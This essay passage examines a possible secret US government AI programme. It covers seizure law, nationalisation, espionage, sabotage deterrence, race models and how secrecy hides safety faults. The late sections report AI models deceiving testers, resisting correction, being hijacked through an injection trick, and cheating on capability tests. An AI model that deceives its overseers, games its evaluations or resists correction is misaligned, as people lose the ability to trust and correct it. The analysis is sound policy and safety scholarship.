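In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills so that arms production could continue. Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

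Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Neither gave Truman that power. Two statutes did allow seizures, including the original Defense Production Act, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. In 1947, Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes, and had decided against it.

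Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

A president who seized an AI company today would have little law to rely on. Congress let the seizure powers in the Defense Production Act expire in 1953, and a court might infer that Congress does not want presidents to have them. The other statute from the steel case, passed in 1948, still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for military goods. It refers to "articles or materials", so the government would have to argue that a trained model counts as one.

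*Youngstown* gives companies much less protection against losing the government as a customer. Anthropic cited the case to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to drop its products. Lin rejected that claim but ruled for the company on free speech and other grounds.

The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market value, for any private property it takes. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that this includes trade secrets, so taking a company's weights and training methods would be expensive even if the government didn't take its buildings. If OpenAI and Anthropic were worth ten times their combined annual sales, buying both would cost about $1 trillion, or more than eight years of spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. That multiple is an assumption, and investors might well value the companies more highly.

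A seizure would give the government the data centres and the current models, but staff could resign. An AI company that loses its researchers will soon have an outdated model, unlike a steel mill, which could keep producing the same steel under new owners. The government would therefore have to persuade many of the researchers to stay.

### Nationalisation by Congress

Congress could remove most of the legal obstacles by passing a law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the category of Restricted Data, also gave the government ownership of all fissile material and nearly all facilities for producing it. Private companies still ran many of the plants under contract. In 1954, Congress allowed private companies to own reactors.

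A similar law for AI could make the government the owner of every data centre above a certain size, or license a single developer. This is the only one of the six powers that could create a legal monopoly, because it could forbid everyone else from competing. But in 1946 the government already owned the nuclear industry and had hardly anyone to buy out. With AI, the government would have to take over companies with many customers and investors, who would all have reason to oppose the law.

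Congress could also take control without taking ownership. The government ran the country's railways from the end of 1917 until 1920 and paid their owners, who kept the title. Doing the same with the AI companies would be cheaper than buying them, and easier to end after an emergency.

### Arguments for a government project

Aschenbrenner expected AI to soon be able to do the work of AI researchers, which would lead to superintelligence. The first country to have it could gain a decisive military advantage. He thought that private companies could not protect such a technology from Chinese spies, and that no government would leave it under the control of a start-up's executives. He therefore predicted a government project, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location between late 2026 and 2028. The companies would join more or less voluntarily, somewhat as defence contractors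 do.

Some of this has begun. The NSA now examines unreleased models, and AI does a growing share of the companies' research. But each company still runs its own research, and officials have so far responded to the risk of theft by offering help with security.

One common objection is that the American military also depends on electricity, steel and computers, and the government left those industries mostly private. It keeps only the last steps secret, such as the design of a bomber. It could likewise buy ordinary AI models and classify the data and tools that it adds to them. This works well if AI is a general-purpose input, but less well if a model is dangerous as soon as someone copies it, as one skilled at hacking, like Mythos, might be.

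The congressional commission that called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 proposed fairly mild measures. It wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give their supplies the highest priority under the Defense Production Act. The case for this is that it would speed up American development without the expense and legal difficulties of a takeover. But a priority order would mostly move scarce chips and electricity from one American buyer to another.

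The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants public ownership for different reasons. He argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that a few very rich people control a technology that their own employees think could kill everyone, and that the public cannot check what happens inside their laboratories. The companies also expect to eliminate many office jobs and are becoming part of the national security state. Ackerman concludes that the people should take over the companies without paying the owners.

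Ackerman's argument deals with accountability, which a plan based only on competition with China can ignore. But the proposal is legally weak. Ackerman wants to use the Defense Production Act to take control of the companies, though the Act no longer allows seizures, and taking them without payment would violate the Fifth Amendment. Public ownership would also put the technology under the government whose security agencies Ackerman distrusts, unless Congress created new ways to supervise them.

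### Arguments against nationalisation

In *Soft Nationalization*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke think that the US government wants control over particular uses of AI, such as hacking and weapons development, and can get it without owning the companies. They expect officials to add controls gradually as new dangers appear. In one of their scenarios, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers with enormous salaries, and the US government responds with limited measures.

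The events of 2026 fit Cheng and Katzke's account better than any other. Officials obtained early access to models, changed the terms of military contracts and blocked two models with export controls, all without buying a share in a leading AI developer. The account is less convincing about a sudden crisis, because most of the obstacles it lists, such as lawsuits and the cost of compensation, would matter little to a government that believed a rival was months away from superintelligence.

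Free-market critics such as the R Street Institute object to government control of AI in general. The best economic argument for their view is that the big technology companies invest so heavily in AI because they hope to profit from it. If investors thought the government was about to take over the industry, they would stop paying for data centres, and taxpayers would have to replace their money or accept slower progress. Even a serious public debate about nationalisation could deter some investment.

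A government that wants the best AI has good reason to leave the companies in private hands as long as they cooperate. The case for a takeover becomes much stronger if they stop cooperating, or if officials decide that several competing companies cannot keep the technology safe. Even then, the government might need only the model weights, the compute and a few hundred people.

### How China directs its AI companies

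The Chinese government can direct private companies without a formal takeover. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. State-backed funds have also bought 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the country's leading AI developers. These stakes, China's version of golden shares, come with the right to appoint a director.

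Chinese authorities also restrict where AI staff and technology can go. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, to see whether it complied with Chinese export controls. An American official who wanted to keep a researcher from travelling would normally have to go to court or revoke the researcher's security clearance, if they had one.

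Officials also influence which chips the companies use. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, as part of an effort to build up Chinese suppliers.

This control does not amount to a state monopoly. Several private companies compete to build the best Chinese model, and many release their models' weights for anyone to download. State direction can also slow a company down. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the authorities encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's chips, according to the Financial Times. The company had persistent technical problems and returned to Nvidia's chips for training.

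## Whether a secret programme stays secret, and how rivals react

A government with a secret AI programme has to hide the programme's existence, its discoveries and its models' weights. Construction, chip orders and electricity use can reveal the programme to outsiders. Staff can pass on discoveries from memory, and the weights can leak if someone copies the files. A rival that learns only that the programme exists gains no technology, but it may respond by starting its own programme, stealing from this one or attacking it.

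### Spies and silence in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Germany, Japan and most Americans, but not from the Soviet Union. Soviet agents in Britain were reporting on plans for an atomic bomb by autumn 1941, before the American project had its name.

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched Western physics journals in a library for reactions to the discovery and found none. Articles on nuclear fission, recently one of the busiest subjects in physics, had almost stopped, and the best-known researchers in the field were no longer publishing. Flerov concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Stalin approved one that autumn, though reports from Soviet spies may have influenced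 him more than the letter did.

A foreign analyst would learn less from a drop in published research today, because the leading AI companies already publish so little that a further drop might look normal. But an analyst could still notice if several well-known researchers left their companies and did not appear anywhere else.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos from August 1944, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, weeks before the first test. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, separately passed on information about the same design. The army had limited what people working on one part of the project could learn about the others. But Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, let its scientists discuss each other's problems so that they would solve them faster, which also let spies learn more.

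The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but the American monopoly still lasted four years because the Soviet Union also had to find uranium and build reactors. A thief who steals a finished AI model needs much less material and equipment, since running a model takes only a small fraction of the chips used to train it.

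### How ideas and weights leak

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports that, according to researchers at leading AI companies, some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. If so, searching bags or computers would not stop an employee from leaving with one. Espionage of this kind shortens the time that results stay secret, and so shortens any lead that depends on them.

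Model weights are easier to guard because the files are large. Copying 2 terabytes over an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit a second takes less than five hours. If the laboratory limits all outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second, copying the same amount takes about six months. The laboratory also has to keep out portable drives, which can hold a whole model.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, have defined five levels of security for AI weights. The highest is meant to withstand the best state spying agencies, which can put more than 1,000 people on an operation. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), this might require a sealed building, computers with no outside connection, hardware checked for hidden flaws, and constant monitoring of staff. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, pointed out that most researchers do not need to read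 the full weights, so only a small group would have to work under the strictest rules. That would protect the weights better than the ideas behind the model, which many more people need to know.

Using a model creates further risks. Outsiders have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it questions, and Nevo knew of no reliable way to prevent the extraction of a model's weights once it is connected to the internet. A secret programme could keep its model offline, but it would then lose many of the model's uses. The programme's successes might also give it away. The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible, and a rival might similarly infer from a series of unusually skilful cyberattacks that an AI model capable of them was possible.

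### "America's Superintelligence Project"

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how the United States could run and protect a national project to build superintelligence. They interviewed more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers and data-centre builders. In November 2024 they took some of the former soldiers and intelligence officers to inspect a working data centre.

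One of the soldiers thought that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a key component of the $2 billion site. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The Harrises withheld the method but reported that simple additions would block the cheapest versions of the attack.

They also found weaknesses in the supply of parts. Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that saboteurs could exploit. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small controllers that monitor temperature and power inside servers. These run even when the server is off, so whoever controls one has privileged access to the machine. In a live demonstration, hackers worked out the design of a small AI model only from the electricity its hardware used.

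The companies' security was poor. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable weights, and said managers had left them unfixed for months. One researcher estimated that well over half of the companies' research staff were born abroad, and former intelligence officers said the Chinese state pressures those with relatives in China.

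Harris and Harris made many recommendations, including these:

- Build new data centres, designed with help from people who have carried out sabotage themselves, because the old ones probably cannot be made secure enough.
- Manufacture the critical parts in the United States, and find a replacement for ASPEED's controllers.
- Vet staff faster and more thoroughly than the ordinary clearance system does, and find a way to admit trusted foreigners.
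- Put the sites far from cities, partly to limit the harm to civilians if someone attacks.
- Disrupt Chinese AI projects from the start, because defence alone would not protect the American one.

They thought the Energy Department should probably oversee the project, but that companies should do most of the technical work.

The Harrises judged that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Outsiders cannot check much of what they report, because they blacked out many passages and most of their witnesses are anonymous. The public cases they cite, such as that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets, show that theft happens but not that every leading laboratory has been penetrated. Their evidence on physical weaknesses is better, because it comes from people who inspected a real site and from the site's head of security.

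The Harrises planned for a project that China would know about from the beginning, because everyone they asked agreed that the United States could not hide the project's energy use. Secrecy would protect only the discoveries and the weights.

### Whether one project is easier to guard than several

Guarding one project may be easier than guarding several. Suppose five companies hold roughly the same secrets and each has a 10% chance of losing them to spies in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one company loses them is about 41%. Merging the companies into one project as secure as any one of them would cut the risk to 10%. The merged project could also afford better guards, and the government could assign its counterintelligence agencies to protect it.

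But a single project would also attract more spies, because it would hold everything worth stealing and rivals could target it with all the people they had spread across five companies. In this example, the merger's benefit disappears if their chance of success rises from 10% to 41%. A merger also exposes each company's secrets to more people, unless the project keeps its teams apart.

The danger of physical attack is a clearer argument against a merger. Harris and Harris expected the project's data centre to become a "magnet for sabotage". If five companies are working separately, an attacker who destroys one company's site leaves the other four still working. A single project could reduce this risk by spreading its machines over several sites, but intelligence specialists told the Harrises that spies could too easily tap the cables connecting the sites.

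### Whether outsiders could find a hidden data centre

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimated how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. At a tenth of that size, the cooling looks much like a hospital's. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state actively concealing its work could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they thought the upper end would be difficult.

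Chip sales also limit how secret a programme can be. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips made so far, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that much of the remainder was traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Even a classified programme has probably bought its chips through a channel that left records, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). But a foreign government can know that Microsoft owns a chip without knowing who is using it.

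Hiding the electricity use is harder for a frontier-scale project. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated that completing a training run of 10^27 operations, about two and a half times the largest known in mid-2025, in two years would take roughly 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. Only about fifty American industrial sites, such as refineries and steel mills, use so much power that 32 megawatts would be less than a fifth of their consumption.

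Two years is also too long for a training run. Parshall notes that a developer who starts later, with better chips and methods and more money, eventually overtakes a slow run. At recent rates of improvement, a run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting. Finishing the same run in that time would take about 108,000 chips and 170 megawatts, slightly more than the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten thought a state might hide. An agency that wanted to stay ahead of the companies would probably need several times as many chips.

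A state could hide the work by splitting it among many small sites. Parshall estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 130 hidden clusters of 16 chips. Inspectors who visited about 2,650 randomly chosen sites a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one within two years. But this assumes inspectors can enter any building and trust the electricity meters. A foreign intelligence agency can do neither, and the government it is watching may control the meter data.

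A state could power and cool 100,000 chips on the seabed but would struggle to repair them, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 chips, the work was unexpectedly interrupted about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, work on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour, and technicians could not enter the sealed capsules to make repairs. Installing the capsules would also require special ships that outsiders can track. Teague and colleagues thought a state would be more likely to use an underground site or a disguised factory. It might even power such a site off the grid, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range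 of the reactors on some aircraft carriers.

The easiest way to keep a programme secret may be to hide the user instead of the data centre. Cloud companies sometimes keep their customers secret, so even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it, as Epoch AI acknowledged in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. If an agency rented part of a large commercial site, satellite images would show nothing new. A rival would know that the chips existed but would need a spy, or access to the company's computers, to learn what they were used for.

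### The threat of sabotage

A rival that discovers a bid for monopoly might try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that this threat already restrains the major powers. They call the situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

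Their argument starts from the rival's position. If another state builds a superintelligence and controls it, that state can dominate everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. The rival has reason to prevent both outcomes, and has several ways to do so, from mild to severe:

1. Spy on the developer's staff and computers.
2. Secretly corrupt the training data or weights, or make chips fail more often.
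3. Openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply through computer networks.
4. Bomb the data centre or its power station.
5. Threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that no state could fully protect itself. Above-ground data centres cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. A deep underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push the project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that expected sabotage would therefore not attempt a monopoly. They reject an American Manhattan Project in a desert compound because satellites would see it and China would not wait for it to succeed.

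They want governments to keep the standoff stable by explaining in advance which actions would provoke which responses, building data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services.

### Why sabotage might not deter

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Outsiders can count chips and data centres, but a better training method would not show up in those counts. A state might therefore miss a rival's decisive advance, or attack a project that was not close to one.

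The strategy also requires projects to be secure enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet open enough for other states to see and sabotage them, as Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. A government that followed the Harrises' advice would try to close the gaps this deterrence relies on.

Sabotage may only delay a project. A developer can keep a copy of its weights somewhere safe, so destroying a data centre stops further training but does not remove the model. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium. An attacked AI project might also resume in secret, and its government would probably find it easier to fund.

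A threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centres may not be believable. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Secret sabotage is less risky, because training runs often go wrong anyway and the developer may not realise that someone interfered. But if the rival government blames its own engineers for the failure, it has no reason to give up.

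The sabotage argument is more convincing as a warning of what rivals might do than as a description of a stable balance. No public evidence shows that a state has sabotaged a rival's frontier training run, even though companies in both countries openly want to build superintelligence. Either governments don't yet believe that anyone is close to building it, or they are less willing to attack than the argument assumes.

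### "The Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for an American race to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed opponent, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman examine what follows from these assumptions without claiming that either is true.

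If China understands the stakes, it will regard an American project as a threat to its survival. If it can spy on the project, it can use what it steals to keep up, and the United States gains no lasting lead. If it cannot, it has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways out:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race against it.
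- The United States might hide its progress, which they think unlikely because China could watch energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- China might think it could win. Then the race would be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

They add that the winner might lose control of its AI, or that whoever commanded it might end democracy at home. A race could also do harm before it ends. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

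Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. The table gives the value of each outcome to one state in their numerical example.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. That threshold depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is set at 2 here. If a state values it at 9, it needs to be at least 50% sure that its rival will hold back. If it values it at more than 10, it should race whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. People who want a race mostly place a high value on winning, so the example will not persuade them unless they first accept that the dangers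 are severe.

The choice between successful espionage and war also leaves out other outcomes. Spies may learn some secrets and miss others, leaving the leader several months ahead. The Manhattan Project leaked badly and still gave the United States a four-year monopoly, during which the Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb and did not attack. Katzke and Futerman could reasonably answer that the atomic monopoly was not decisive, since the United States had few bombs at first and could not have disarmed the Soviet Union with them. But in that case, the best historical precedent neither supports nor refutes their prediction of an attack.

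Harris and Harris report that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China on superintelligence seriously, and they thought the technology to verify an agreement was years away. They believe that the race has already begun, and that an American company close to success would provoke the same theft and sabotage as a government project. Katzke and Futerman are less pessimistic about verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would be so large and so distinct from ordinary AI that inspectors could recognise it. The estimates of hidden sites support this argument for the largest training runs, but not for smaller projects or for secret work inside a commercial data centre.

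### The American and Chinese talks of autumn 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about these dangers. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could be useful if a data centre failed for unknown reasons and one side suspected the other of causing it.

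Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that this did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

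The reported terms do not limit training runs, provide for inspections or rule out sabotage. They also do not define what either country would treat as a bid for monopoly, so either could provoke the other by accident. A government could keep humans in charge of every military decision and still build its most advanced AI in secret.

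## How secrecy affects the safety of the AI being built

A secret programme could also cause a disaster by accident. Its AI might pursue goals its builders did not intend and resist their attempts to correct it, which researchers call loss of control. A government that has absorbed or shut down its domestic rivals has less reason to cut corners, but secrecy leaves fewer people to notice mistakes.

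### Why one project might be more careful

Competing companies have reason to lower their safety standards when a rival gets ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse pointed out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could decide which dangerous abilities would halt training, and no domestic competitor could gain by ignoring the rule. If the project was a year ahead of everyone else, it could use several months of that lead for testing.

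A secret programme could also keep a dangerous result to itself. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modelled a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its AI and can publish a warning. The warning helps defenders repair the software at risk, but a rival may also take it as a sign that the laboratory has made progress, and speed up. An advanced laboratory has more to lose from this, so it stays silent more often. As an example of a quick reaction, Ding cites OpenAI, which began working on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

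However, Ding's model does not support total silence. If a laboratory's only gain from a warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt everyone, it will issue the warning only when the good it does outweighs the harm from the rival's reaction. Its warnings therefore make everyone safer on balance. A secret programme could warn defenders confidentially, if officials did not prefer to keep the flaw secret for use in espionage.

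Barnett and Scher, who favour a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development, rated a US national project low on the risk of misuse but high on the risk of losing control, and lightly regulated private development high on both. They accept that a national project could impose safeguards centrally, but they expect it to start an arms race with other countries.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race between *n* teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1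 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it values that at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters much more than shortcuts.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They started with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, so that each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* · *e* more than letting a rival win, so the team gains ε · *s* · *e*/µ. It also loses ε/*n*, because its AI is now more likely to fail if it does win. The gain and the loss balance at

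*s* = µ / (*e* · *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x* / (*e* · *n* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader considers only Δ, its lead over the second team, and chooses *s* = Δ/*e*. Even a very capable team then takes great risks if a rival is close behind.

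The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Having fewer rival teams can reduce the risk, which is a good argument for centralisation. If five hostile teams merge into two, say one American and one Chinese, the risk falls from 67% to 33% when each team knows only its own capability. A single team with no rivals anywhere would gain nothing from shortcuts and would take every precaution. But more teams can be safer if skill matters far more than shortcuts. At µ = 10, with *e* = 1 and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

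Knowledge of teams' capabilities usually increases the danger. With two hostile teams, the risk rises from zero when neither knows its own or the other's capabilities to 42% when both know everything. But when skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

### An agency that watches without being watched

An agency that inspects private models and hides its own knows more about its rivals than they know about it. Armstrong and colleagues did not model this case, but it is easy to add by making one of the two hostile teams in the table an agency that sees its rival's score before choosing its own safety level. The rival still knows only its own capability.

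The agency will take just enough shortcuts to win. The rival's best choice is still to set its safety level at half its capability, as it was when neither side could see the other. The agency now wins 75% of races instead of 50%, but the overall chance of disaster stays at 33%.

Surveillance helps the agency win, but the agency is careful only when it has a large lead. In a third of its victories, it is far enough ahead to take every precaution. In another third, the rival is more capable and the agency wins only by cutting safety, so its AI causes a disaster in two-thirds of these cases. With these numbers, the extra caution and the extra recklessness cancel out.

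### Where the model's assumptions fail

In the model, the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023). They found that when states share information about their capabilities, those that learn they are far apart compete less, while those that learn they are close cut safety to win. The loss of safety outweighs the reduced competition only if a small lead almost decides the race. In their illustration, the balance changes when a lead of 0.1 in score gives about a 65% chance of winning. Nobody knows how decisive small leads are in AI, so the warning against sharing information is weaker than it first appears.

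Secrecy can also make a country race against a lead that does not exist. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had 4, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount. A rival that suspects a secret American AI programme could make the same mistake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that its officials might tolerate a risk above 10% of losing control of the AI if the alternative was to fall behind.

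Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time in response to each other. Both can then keep to the pace of safety research, because each knows that if it races, the other will too. This becomes harder when progress is hidden. Suppose safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development, and each firm sees the other's progress 12 months late. A firm that secretly races will gain a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress before its rival notices.

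In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy is harmful only when the risk of disaster is intermediate. If the risk is low enough, the firms race even when they can see each other's progress, and if it is high enough, they hold back even when they cannot. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, an American programme that hid everything would give up one way of persuading China to slow down.

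The most important assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* is that teams know how much risk they are taking. In its model, a team that chooses a safety level of 0.9 faces exactly a 10% chance of disaster. Real developers cannot measure risk this precisely, and even a cautious team may overlook a fatal fault. The model therefore leaves out the main way secrecy could make AI more dangerous, which is by preventing outsiders from finding faults the team missed.

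### How secrecy hides mistakes

AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that only a few dozen people in a secret project would check whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which concerns to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak.

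The essay distinguishes faults an AI does not try to hide from faults that lead it to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Developers can correct the first kind as they appear, but one fault of the second kind could be catastrophic in a very capable system. A small team might miss such a fault, especially if the AI does much of the research. The essay's author once opposed openness for fear that it would speed up the race, but came to think that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway and that the Chinese government would probably find out about a secret project.

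Dividing secrets into compartments can also mean that the people closest to a hazard don't know enough to recognise it. Around the end of 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb. He found staff storing the uranium in ways that could have set off a chain reaction. The army had not told them what the uranium was for, and they did not know that water greatly reduces the amount needed for such a reaction. Los Alamos sent another physicist, Richard Feynman, who by his own account had to persuade the officers in charge to let him explain the physics. The staff then changed how they stored the uranium, and nobody was hurt.

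In November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad nuclear power station damaged a reactor of the type later used at Chernobyl. The Soviet authorities kept the details secret, even from operators at other plants. In 1983 engineers testing another of these reactors found that its control rods, which are meant to stop the reaction, could briefly speed it up as they entered the core. The designers promised changes, but the operators' instructions did not explain the danger.

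On 26 April 1986 operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded within seconds. Two workers died that night, and 28 workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. The operators had broken rules and switched off safety systems, so secrecy was only one cause. But secrecy delayed recognition of the hazard even after the explosion. An international advisory group that reviewed the accident that year relied on Soviet accounts and mostly blamed the operators. In 1992, after more information had come out, it put much more weight on the reactor's design.

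An AI project could fail in a similar way. The team that trains a model might see it deceive its testers, while another team, cleared only for its own work, connects the model to a military network without knowing about the deception. A researcher who learned both facts, objected and was overruled could not legally ask colleagues elsewhere for a second opinion.

### What outside researchers have found

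In 2025 and 2026, outsiders found faults in several AI products that the developers had missed or underestimated. Amazon researchers got around the safeguards on Fable 5 within days of its release, although both Anthropic and the US government had tested the model.

In July 2025 CAISI, the government's civilian testing centre, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit them. CAISI combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks the AI, in an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The case shows the value of having a second team test a system, but this team worked for the government, so a secret programme could have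 one too.

Outside reviewers have also found weak reasoning in developers' safety claims. Anthropic argued that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the company had not adequately supported this claim, though METR did not find that the model was dangerous. It thought, for example, that Anthropic's survey of how its staff used the model was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. An earlier METR review (2025) led Anthropic to revise a report on whether its models might commit sabotage.

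Even expert outsiders sometimes cannot tell what a model can do. METR measures a model by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of the tests. METR (2026) put its score at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and considered neither figure reliable. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI had also described such misbehaviour in its own documentation. But a secret programme could easily have chosen one of those figures and relied on it.

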